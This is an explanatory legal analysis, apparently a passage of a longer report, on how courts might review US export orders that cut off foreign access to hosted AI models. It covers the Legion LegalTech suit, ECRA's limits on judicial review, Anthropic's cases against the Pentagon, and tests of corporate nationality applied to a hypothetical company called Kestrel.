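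Foreign customers would gain most from a requirement that the government publish its reasons, because it would help them even if they had no rights of their own. The Center for American Progress proposes access to the courts but does not say who would have it. If only developers could sue, a company in Paris would have to rely on its American supplier to sue, and a supplier that wants to keep good relations with the US government may prefer to wait.

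## Can a company or its customers challenge an order in court?

A customer can sue without waiting for its supplier. Legion LegalTech, a software company, did so on June 23, 2026, eleven days after Lutnick's first letter, when it asked a federal court in Washington to set the letter aside. Legion dropped the case once Fable 5 was available again, so no court decided whether export controls can block foreigners' access to a hosted model. The next challenger will also have to deal with the exemption Congress gave BIS from most of the law that companies normally use to sue federal agencies.

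### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It is an American company based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models and called the harm from losing them "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It said it could never regain the market position it was losing to competitors.

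MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes the claims. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that every frontier model can review code for flaws, the ability that worried the government (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). It also invoked the exemption for informational materials. Legion wanted the judge to vacate the letter and planned to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the restrictions during the case.

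Because Anthropic had switched the models off, Legion had to show that the government was responsible. Its complaint said that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had obeyed only under threat of penalties. That argument is convincing for the Canadian developers, whom the letter covered. Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, but a court would probably have attributed that to the letter too, since Anthropic had no lawful way to keep serving everyone.

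Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and Legion withdrew the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether a federal agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure" without warning, evidence or process (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

### Could the case have continued?

Federal courts decide only live disputes, and by July Legion was asking a judge to cancel restrictions that no longer applied. Two exceptions to that rule might have helped Legion.

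Courts will hear a dispute that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too soon for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. Eighteen days is too short for that review. On the second condition, Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the requirement. The government would have replied that any new order would concern a different flaw, and perhaps a different model, so Legion would not face the same action again.

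The other exception applies when a defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct. The defendant must then show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off its No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because that promise did not rule out relisting him later. Lutnick promised even less, since he expressly reserved the power to act again.

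Legion could therefore probably have continued the case, but it would have been paying for a ruling that mostly benefited other companies. It already had the access that an injunction would have restored, and the government is generally immune from claims for damages in this kind of lawsuit.

### What ECRA leaves open to review

A company that sues a federal agency usually relies on the APA. It can argue that the agency ignored the evidence, failed to explain itself or skipped a required procedure. But section 4821 of ECRA exempts officials' functions under that statute from most of the APA, including the judicial review provisions in sections 701 to 706. BIS therefore does not have to defend its reasoning in an ordinary APA case. This matters a great deal for the June letter, because its lack of explanation was one of its most obvious weaknesses.

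A company can still bring two kinds of claim. The first is that BIS violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court does not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress has made that very clear. The second is that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

An ultra vires claim is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases in which an agency has acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already applied a similar test to ECRA in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow this. The court refused to suspend the restriction because the company couldn't show a clear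 violation of the statute. The case suggests that a foreign company can at least get a hearing.

This test weakens the best argument against the June letter. BIS's regulations and past advice suggest that using a hosted model does not "release" it, but the statute defines an export more loosely than the regulation does. A judge might agree that Lutnick misread the regulation and still find that he had not violated a specific prohibition from Congress.

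A challenger has a stronger argument under Section 4817, because officials apparently skipped the interagency process it requires. But the department could ask the court to uphold the letter under the military-intelligence rule alone, so a challenger would have to defeat both grounds.

Legion's APA claim would almost immediately have faced the exemption in section 4821. Legion could have replied that the exemption covers only what officials do under ECRA, and that the June letter fell outside ECRA. But to accept that reply, a judge would first have had to find that the department exceeded the statute, which returns the argument to the ultra vires test.

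A company could also disobey the order and challenge it as a defense when the government brings a case, but few would risk criminal penalties to do so.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts his argument that the license requirement stopped him from teaching his own algorithm or discussing it at conferences. He called the requirement a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that his code was speech.

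By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, the Commerce Department had taken over these controls. In 1999 a panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. They also objected to the licensing procedure, because officials had wide discretion, there was no deadline once an application went to the President, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case. But the government relaxed its rules and the court never issued a final ruling, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

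Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code even though a computer can also run it. But the court accepted that national security might justify restricting code for what it does, if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it.

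A lawyer for Anthropic would find both cases useful, although their value depends on what the government has restricted.

The argument is weakest for **weights**, which are billions of learned numbers that nobody can read. Bernstein and Junger won because people can read source code. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A researcher might answer that laboratories share their findings by publishing weights, which others study to learn how a model works. That answer would help the developer of an open-weight model more than Anthropic, which wants to show its weights only to its own employees.

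**Access** is harder to classify. Logging in expresses no message, so the government could describe a ban on foreign users as a limit on a commercial service. But people use these models to write, so a ban also prevents what they would have written with them. Mark and Scher regard restrictions on API access as a prior restraint that courts would probably accept if the approval process had adequate safeguards. The June letter had hardly any, and the license procedure behind it still has some of the defects that the *Bernstein* panel criticized. A disputed application can still go to the President, and section 4821 rules out the usual judicial review.

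Free speech is the strongest argument for **outputs**. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people create with a language model, although the model has no speech rights of its own. A lawyer who uses Legion's software to draft a brief is plainly expressing something. A working program for breaking into a power grid is different, because it is valuable mainly for what it does. Under *Junger*, the government would still have to show that restricting such a program helps, and Anthropic's tests of weaker models would be good evidence against that claim.

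A foreign company would need an American ally to bring any of these claims. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. So the customer in Toronto couldn't bring the claim herself, but Anthropic or an American firm that works with her could. The Brazilian student in Boston has a better position because he is in the United States.

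### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. That usually means notice and a chance to respond, although officials can act first in an emergency.

The best precedent for a company facing a national security order is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls was an American company with Chinese owners, and President Obama had ordered it to sell four wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property.

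Anthropic could make a similar argument about the June letter. It says officials gave it only verbal evidence, and the letter took effect immediately. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor problem for a system that approves models before release, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and signed contracts to supply it, so it had more to lose than a developer waiting for permission. Legion could rely on its own contract, but a court might regard a customer's loss as a side effect of an order addressed to someone else.

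The government would argue that it couldn't wait, because anyone might use the jailbreak at any moment. That is a serious reason for acting on June 12, but a less convincing one for explaining nothing over the next two weeks. Even so, a company that wins on due process usually gets only a better procedure. The department could hand over its unclassified evidence, read the company's reply and issue the same order again.

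### Whether Congress clearly gave this power

Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation before an agency can run an approval system for AI models. The doctrine would also be relevant to a worldwide ban on a leading commercial product, because Congress gave BIS power over exports but never mentioned hosted models.

The government has two good replies. Congress passed ECRA to let officials restrict emerging technology for security reasons, so the order is much closer to that law's purpose than a tariff is to the purpose of a sanctions law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases.

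Section 4821 creates another difficulty for the challenger. The major questions doctrine helps when Congress has not clearly authorized something, but an ultra vires claim generally requires proof that Congress clearly prohibited it. A court could perhaps reconcile the two standards by treating a huge, unauthorized power as entirely outside the statute. Until one does, the doctrine is probably more useful as an argument for reading ECRA narrowly than as a separate ground for striking down an order.

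### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon come closest to testing how courts would treat a security order against an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under one of them, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., and the two suits had opposite outcomes.

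| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a law on buying sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
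| Notice | The department should have given it first and had shown no urgency | The department could give it afterwards because it had to move quickly |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside | The judges upheld the designation, two to one |

The administration's case in California lacked evidence. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but by the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once the military has installed them. The government's remaining argument was that officials couldn't trust a company that had behaved in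 an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same official had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. She asked whether the speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have acted the same way without it. She cited Hegseth's public complaint about the company's "arrogance" and the two years in which officials had accepted the same restrictions and praised Claude. She also held that the department had violated section 3252, and that no law let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

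The appeals judges in Washington were reviewing a broader statute than the one Lin had interpreted, and they had "no quarrel" with her reading, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. It accepted that the company meant well, but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about deception, rather than a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

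Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment. The government's appeal of her earlier preliminary injunction was still open in October.

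Lin's ruling is of limited use against an export order. Much of it rests on the APA, which section 4821 makes largely unavailable in export cases. The only main claim Anthropic lost in her court was an ultra vires claim, and an export challenger would have to rely on that type of claim for any argument about the statute. Her free-speech reasoning also depended on unusually candid statements by officials. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, cited military intelligence, and the events before it concerned a jailbreak. A judge might conclude, as the D.C. Circuit did about the contract, that officials were reacting to what Anthropic refused to do rather than to what it said.

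But her ruling shows that a constitutional claim can force the government to reveal how little evidence it has. Lin noted that courts in her region typically allow evidence from outside the agency's record when they hear such claims. In a challenge to the June letter, that evidence could include the technical evaluations that Kessler referred to, which the department has never published.

### Why Anthropic negotiated in June

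Anthropic sued the Pentagon ten days after Trump and Hegseth's announcements, so it was willing to take the administration to court. But it did not sue in June. While Legion was suing, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. It did not explain why it chose not to sue, but the timing suggests a good reason.

In March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic filed its complaint, but delayed it for seven more days so that the government could appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. If Anthropic had sued over the export letter on June 12 and a court had moved just as quickly, the injunction would have taken effect on July 6, five days after Fable 5 was back on July 1. A court in Washington might have given no early relief at all. In April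 the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, weighing the department's needs in wartime against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Section 4821 would also have made Anthropic's legal position weaker in June than in March, and a long court case would have hurt it more. The Pentagon's designation mainly threatened its business with the government and military contractors, while the export letter had cut off every customer from its newest models.

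Anthropic could also satisfy the government in June without giving up anything fundamental. The Commerce Department was worried about a jailbreak, and Anthropic could train a classifier to block it. The Pentagon, in contrast, wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions that the company considered essential to its purpose, and no technical fix could settle that dispute.

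## How does the law decide which country a company belongs to?

American law has no single test of a company's nationality. The test in Lutnick's June 12 letter was whether a customer was organized under American law. BIS's newest chip rule uses the location of the headquarters of the company at the top of a corporate group, and Anthropic's own terms of service use the customer's ownership and control. The same company can therefore count as American under one of these rules and Chinese under another.

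Kestrel is an invented company that makes software for ports. Kestrel US is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in Austin, Texas. Its parent, Kestrel Singapore, owns all of it and runs the group from Singapore. A Beijing company owns 30 percent of the parent and an unrelated Shenzhen company owns 25 percent. The founders and a few other Singaporeans hold the remaining 45 percent.

### Place of incorporation

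Under the EAR, a company is a foreign person if it is not organized under American law, regardless of who owns it. Kestrel Singapore is therefore a foreign person and Kestrel US is not. If the June letter had stayed in force, Anthropic could lawfully have served Kestrel US's American employees in Austin, provided it could identify them, but it could not have served anyone at the parent company.

Anyone can look up where a company is registered, so a test based on registration is easy to apply, but it is also easy to get around. A Chinese group can set up a Delaware subsidiary within days, and the subsidiary will not count as a foreign person. BIS was worried about this in January 2025, when it told American cloud companies to be wary of training models for the American subsidiaries of foreign groups.

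The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, also relied on incorporation in its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company with its registered office in Toronto. Its subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain, and Belgium said that Belgians owned most of its shares. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain over the shareholders' losses and lost by 15 votes to one. The judges held that only Canada could bring a claim for harm to the company itself. They feared that if every shareholder's government could sue, governments all over the world would bring competing claims over a company whose shares changed hands often.

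Besides the registration, the judges took into account that the company had kept its accounts and share register in Canada and had held board meetings there for many years. The judgment is therefore less helpful to a company whose only link with a country is a mailbox.

Under this approach, Singapore, but not China, could take up a complaint on behalf of Kestrel Singapore. But the judgment is about which government may act for an injured company, so it does not prevent the United States from treating Kestrel as Chinese when deciding what Americans may sell to it.

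### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

A company's headquarters is where its managers run it from. Moving the managers is harder than changing a registration, although some companies do relocate. The test is also less precise. If a group has its registered office in Singapore, its chief executive in London and most of its engineers in Shenzhen, lawyers could reasonably disagree about where its headquarters is. Kestrel is an easier case, since the subsidiary is headquartered in Austin and the parent in Singapore.

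In October 2023, BIS began to require a license to send controlled chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The requirement applies worldwide, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Frankfurt counts as Chinese for this purpose, even though it is a German company under German law. Otherwise, the group could buy restricted chips through the subsidiary. Morrison Foerster adds that China includes Hong Kong under American export controls.

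The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later applied the same test to remote users, who never receive a chip. In a January rule, BIS (2026) told applicants for certain chip licenses to list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. That gave officials information about remote users ten months before BIS restricted their access.

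Kestrel's ultimate parent is probably Kestrel Singapore, because neither Chinese shareholder has a majority. If the Beijing company bought the Shenzhen company's shares, it would own 55 percent, and the ultimate parent would probably be in Beijing. Chinese companies would own as much of Kestrel as before, but BIS would treat the whole group differently.

Individual owners are also a difficulty, because BIS refers to an ultimate parent *company*. If a businessman in Beijing owned all of Kestrel Singapore directly, the highest company in the chain would still be Singaporean. BIS could hardly have intended to ignore him, and its newest rule at least requires suppliers to find out about such owners.

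### The November 2026 rule on data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy the most advanced American chips but could rent the same chips from a nearby data center without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been telling cloud companies since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

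The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position but not abandoned it. BIS regulated the supply of chips rather than changing the definition of an export. Since November 19, a supplier has needed a license if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies covered by the October 2023 restrictions. BIS decides applications case by case.

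"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. A Chinese company renting a few dozen chips to adapt a small model is far below it, while one training a frontier model would need many times more.

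An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese groups from the rest. It also expects how BIS adds up capacity to be one of the main subjects of public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

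A data center can also cross the threshold later if its use changes. Whoever has the chips then needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them from the rules, because BIS has ruled out the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

Data centers that were already selling this much computing power to Chinese groups have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they keep selling without one, they "face future export restrictions", so BIS is relying at least partly on these operators' need for more American chips.

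BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting large amounts of computing power in Malaysia to recommend shoes, but the data center needs a license if the retailer wants to train a large language model there.

#### American companies in five countries

The same rule also deleted entry 4E091 for model weights. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up with someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

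This license requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a French competitor doing the same there has to apply for one. Both companies still need to check whether they are serving Chinese corporate groups.

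Kestrel Singapore would need a license to fill a data center in Singapore with advanced chips, but Kestrel US might not, because its headquarters are in Austin. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the exemption as covering companies with American headquarters *or* an American ultimate parent. On that wording, an American subsidiary of a Singaporean group could qualify even if its parent could not, as long as the subsidiary was really the one receiving and using the chips.

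#### The duty to look into ownership

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Ownership alone does not trigger the license requirement, but a supplier that ignores it may miss a fact that does.

Suppose a Malaysian data center wants to rent 1,000 H100s to Kestrel Singapore. That is above the threshold, but Kestrel's ultimate parent is in Singapore, so Kestrel does not count as a Chinese customer. The data center would still find that two Chinese companies own 55 percent of Kestrel, and would then have to check whether either one actually runs it and who will use the chips. The rule covers computing power provided indirectly or for a Chinese company, so the data center would need a license if Kestrel planned to pass most of the capacity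 to its Beijing shareholder.

### Ownership of half or more

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that it believes are involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Suppliers need a license to send these organizations some or all items subject to the EAR. Until September 2025, BIS applied this requirement to a listed company and its local branches, but not to a separate subsidiary unless it listed the subsidiary too. A listed company could set up a new firm under another name and keep buying until BIS listed that firm.

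The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the Affiliates Rule, modeled on a rule that OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, had used for years. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own 50 percent or more. The rule covers owners on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users, as well as certain people and companies under OFAC sanctions.

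The Affiliates Rule counts Chinese owners only if they are on one of these lists or if listed companies own at least half of them, so it is not strictly a test of nationality. If neither of Kestrel's Chinese shareholders meets either condition, the rule does not affect Kestrel. The rest of this section assumes that both are on the Entity List.

BIS combines the stakes of different listed owners. In its own example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent, so the firm is restricted even though neither owner has a majority. Kestrel Singapore would be restricted too, because its listed shareholders own 30 and 25 percent, for a total of 55 percent. The owners do not have to cooperate or even know each other, and they can be on different lists. In an example from the law firm Baker McKenzie, a company owned 48 percent by a firm on the military list and 2 percent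 by one on the Entity List is subject to the stricter Entity List requirements.

BIS does not multiply the percentages when ownership is indirect. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) compares the method to a light switch, with each company either restricted or not. If a listed company owns 50 percent of a second company, which owns 50 percent of a third, both are restricted, even though the listed company's economic share in the third is only 25 percent.

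The same method can leave a company with more listed ownership unrestricted. Suppose a listed company owns 49 percent of a holding company and 40 percent of a factory, and the holding company owns the other 60 percent of the factory. The listed company's total economic share of the factory is 0.49 × 60 + 40, or about 69 percent. But its 49 percent share of the holding company is just below the threshold, so OFAC ignores the holding company's stake in the factory and counts only the direct 40 percent. BIS has not explicitly adopted this part of OFAC's guidance, though Davis Polk thinks it probably would.

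The Affiliates Rule applies only to foreign companies, so it would not cover Kestrel US, even though a restricted company owns all of its shares. Kestrel US would still need a license to export controlled chips or software to its parent in Singapore, because the parent is restricted.

A supplier can violate the rule without knowing that its customer has listed owners. If it knows about a listed owner but cannot determine the size of the stake, it has to apply for a license unless an exception is available. Many private companies do not publish their ownership, so suppliers would probably refuse some eligible customers. BIS expected only 245 more license applications a year, including those from related changes to the treatment of sanctioned persons. That seems low for a rule that made every exporter responsible for knowing who owns its foreign customers, unless BIS thought most suppliers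 would turn down sales rather than apply.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year that November, after a trade truce with China. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule will apply again after that date unless BIS extends the suspension again or withdraws or changes the rule. BIS had asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high and says it will consider them in later rules, so a lower threshold is possible. For now, Kestrel can buy American items that its listed shareholders cannot, provided it does not pass them on.

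### Anthropic's ownership policy

An AI company can also refuse foreign customers on its own initiative. Anthropic already barred use of its models in China and some other places, but Chinese groups were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore extended the ban to companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a place where it does not offer its products. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in those places.

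A commentator quoted by TRT World called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect.

Anthropic reasons that China can legally compel companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services, wherever they operate, and that these companies might use Claude's answers to train competing models. The policy fits these concerns better than a test based on where a company is incorporated, because registering a subsidiary in Delaware does not protect it from instructions that its Chinese owners have to follow. But the policy also excludes companies whose Chinese owners are passive investors and have never asked to see any data.

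Anthropic would probably bar both Kestrel companies. Two companies headquartered in China together own 55 percent of Kestrel Singapore, and through it 55 percent of Kestrel US. Anthropic does not explain how it combines stakes, but it refers to ownership by "companies," and the plural most naturally includes their combined stake. It makes no exception for American subsidiaries, and the restriction applies even if the Chinese owners are not on any government list.

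Anthropic does not need to prove that using Claude is an export, because a seller can generally choose its customers. Enforcing the policy is also easier than obeying the June letter was. Anthropic has to investigate who owns a company, not the citizenship of every employee, and it can cut off a customer when it finds a problem. If it misses a problem, it has failed to enforce its own terms, whereas a mistake under the letter could have been a crime.

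For Kestrel, though, the private rule may be harder to challenge. Under the Affiliates Rule, Kestrel could ask the government committee that manages the Entity List to exclude it from the restrictions on its owners. Anthropic announced no comparable procedure, so Kestrel would have to persuade Anthropic or find another supplier.

### Control without a majority

A shareholder with 30 percent of a company can control it if those shares carry extra votes or if the shareholder has the right to appoint most of the directors. Two shareholders with 55 percent between them may have little control if they never agree. Governments usually worry about whether someone in Beijing can tell the company what to do with its technology, and control is a better guide to that than ownership. But control is much harder for a supplier to check, because the relevant agreements are often private.

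BIS chose the simpler test for the Affiliates Rule, which is based on ownership rather than control. A firm controlled by a listed company does not automatically fall under the rule if the listed company owns less than half of it. However, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a reason for suppliers to investigate further. The committee can also add the controlled firm to the Entity List by name.

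Anthropic's policy is broader because it tests for control, and majority ownership is only one example of control. If the Shenzhen company sold all its shares in Kestrel, Chinese ownership would fall to 30 percent, but Anthropic could still refuse to serve Kestrel if the Beijing company had the right to choose Kestrel's chief executive. Anthropic would first have to find out about that right, which a shareholder register wouldn't show. Officials who review foreign investments can demand to see the agreements that grant such rights, but a software seller usually has to rely on what the customer tells it.

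### Kestrel under every test

The table shows how each test applies to both companies. The Affiliates Rule results are based on the assumptions that the suspension has ended and that both Chinese shareholders are on the Entity List.

| Test | Where it applies | Kestrel Singapore | Kestrel US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | "Foreign person" under the EAR | Foreign | American |
| Own headquarters | BIS's chip rules, together with the ultimate parent | Singaporean | American |
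| Ultimate parent's headquarters | BIS's chip rules, including the November 2026 rule | Singaporean | Singaporean |
| Listed companies own half or more | Affiliates Rule | Restricted | Not covered, because it is American |
| Companies based in China own more than half | Anthropic's policy | Barred | Barred |
| Control without a majority | Anthropic's policy, and a warning sign under BIS's rules | Depends on the shareholders' rights | Depends on the same rights |

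The classifications differ most for Kestrel US. It is American by incorporation and headquarters, its ultimate parent is Singaporean, and Anthropic would reject it as Chinese-owned. If it wants to use Claude, Anthropic's policy is a bigger obstacle than any of the government's current rules.

A very small sale of shares can change the results of the two ownership tests. For example, the Beijing company might keep its 30 percent while the Shenzhen company sells part of its stake to a Singaporean investor.

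| Shenzhen company's stake | Total Chinese stake | Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's ownership threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% | Kestrel Singapore is restricted | Exceeded |
| 20% | 50% | Kestrel Singapore is restricted | Not exceeded |
| 19% | 49% | Not restricted, but suppliers should investigate | Not exceeded |

The two tests give different results at exactly 50 percent, because the BIS rule covers companies owned "50 percent or more" by listed parties, while Anthropic's threshold is "more than 50%". Anthropic could still refuse Kestrel at 50 or even 49 percent if it concluded that the Chinese shareholders controlled the company.

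The drop from 50 to 49 percent would also lift the restrictions on companies further down the ownership chain. If Kestrel Singapore owned half of a joint venture in Malaysia, the venture would be restricted while the listed companies held 50 percent of Kestrel Singapore, but not once they held 49. Their economic share in the venture would fall only from 25 to 24.5 percent.

A threshold this sharp is easy to apply but also easy to plan around, which is presumably why BIS tells suppliers to be careful with large minority stakes. A company can also become restricted without any change in its conduct or ownership. If only the Beijing shareholder were on the Entity List, Kestrel Singapore would have 30 percent listed ownership and would be unrestricted. If BIS then listed the Shenzhen company too, the figure would rise to 55 percent and Kestrel's suppliers would need licenses.

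## What happens when two governments claim the same company or model?

A company claimed by two governments may have to obey both. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore a few months earlier. China ordered the two companies to undo the sale, and they did. No treaty decides whose export rules come first, so several governments can claim authority over one model if its developers worked in one country, its owner is based in another and a copy of its weights is stored in a third.

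### American weights on a European server

Suppose Anthropic keeps a working copy of a model in Frankfurt to serve German customers. The weights are still US-origin. Sending them to Frankfurt was an export, and sending them on to Singapore would be a reexport, which could also need an American license. But because the weights are now on German territory, that transfer might need a European license too, and neither license replaces the other.

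American law currently requires little in this situation. BIS deleted its list entry for model weights in November 2026, so most transfers need a license only if the recipient or intended use is restricted or BIS sends another letter.

If a German company builds a closed American model into its own product, BIS claims authority over that product for most destinations only if controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. Suppose the company pays €3 million for the weights and uses them in a medical system worth €10 million. The American share is 30 percent, but it counts as controlled only if exporting the weights alone to the same destination would require a license. It usually wouldn't, so the controlled share is usually zero. Another worldwide license requirement like Lutnick's could raise the same product's controlled share to 30 percent.

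The foreign direct product rule has no minimum share of American content. It covers certain foreign items made directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made that way. BIS uses the rule to control Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, including those in the Frankfurt data center. BIS gave up its claim to large closed models trained abroad on such chips when it deleted the list entry for weights. If a German company now trains a model from scratch in Frankfurt, the chips are subject to American rules but the weights generally are not.

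Running a model on a European server also weakens the theory that its answers are exports. An answer sent from Frankfurt to Munich doesn't leave the United States, since it is produced in Germany. BIS could call the answer a direct product of American software, but the direct product rule covers only particular technologies and destinations, not ordinary text for a customer in Munich.

The US government does not need that argument if it can give orders to the company running the server. A European server gives a customer little protection from an order like Lutnick's if a company in San Francisco controls the server.

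### China's technology catalogue

China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires licenses for goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026), an overview by the law firm AllBright, reports that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) increasingly forbids anyone in any country from transferring such items of Chinese origin to organizations it has listed. This works much like an American reexport control.

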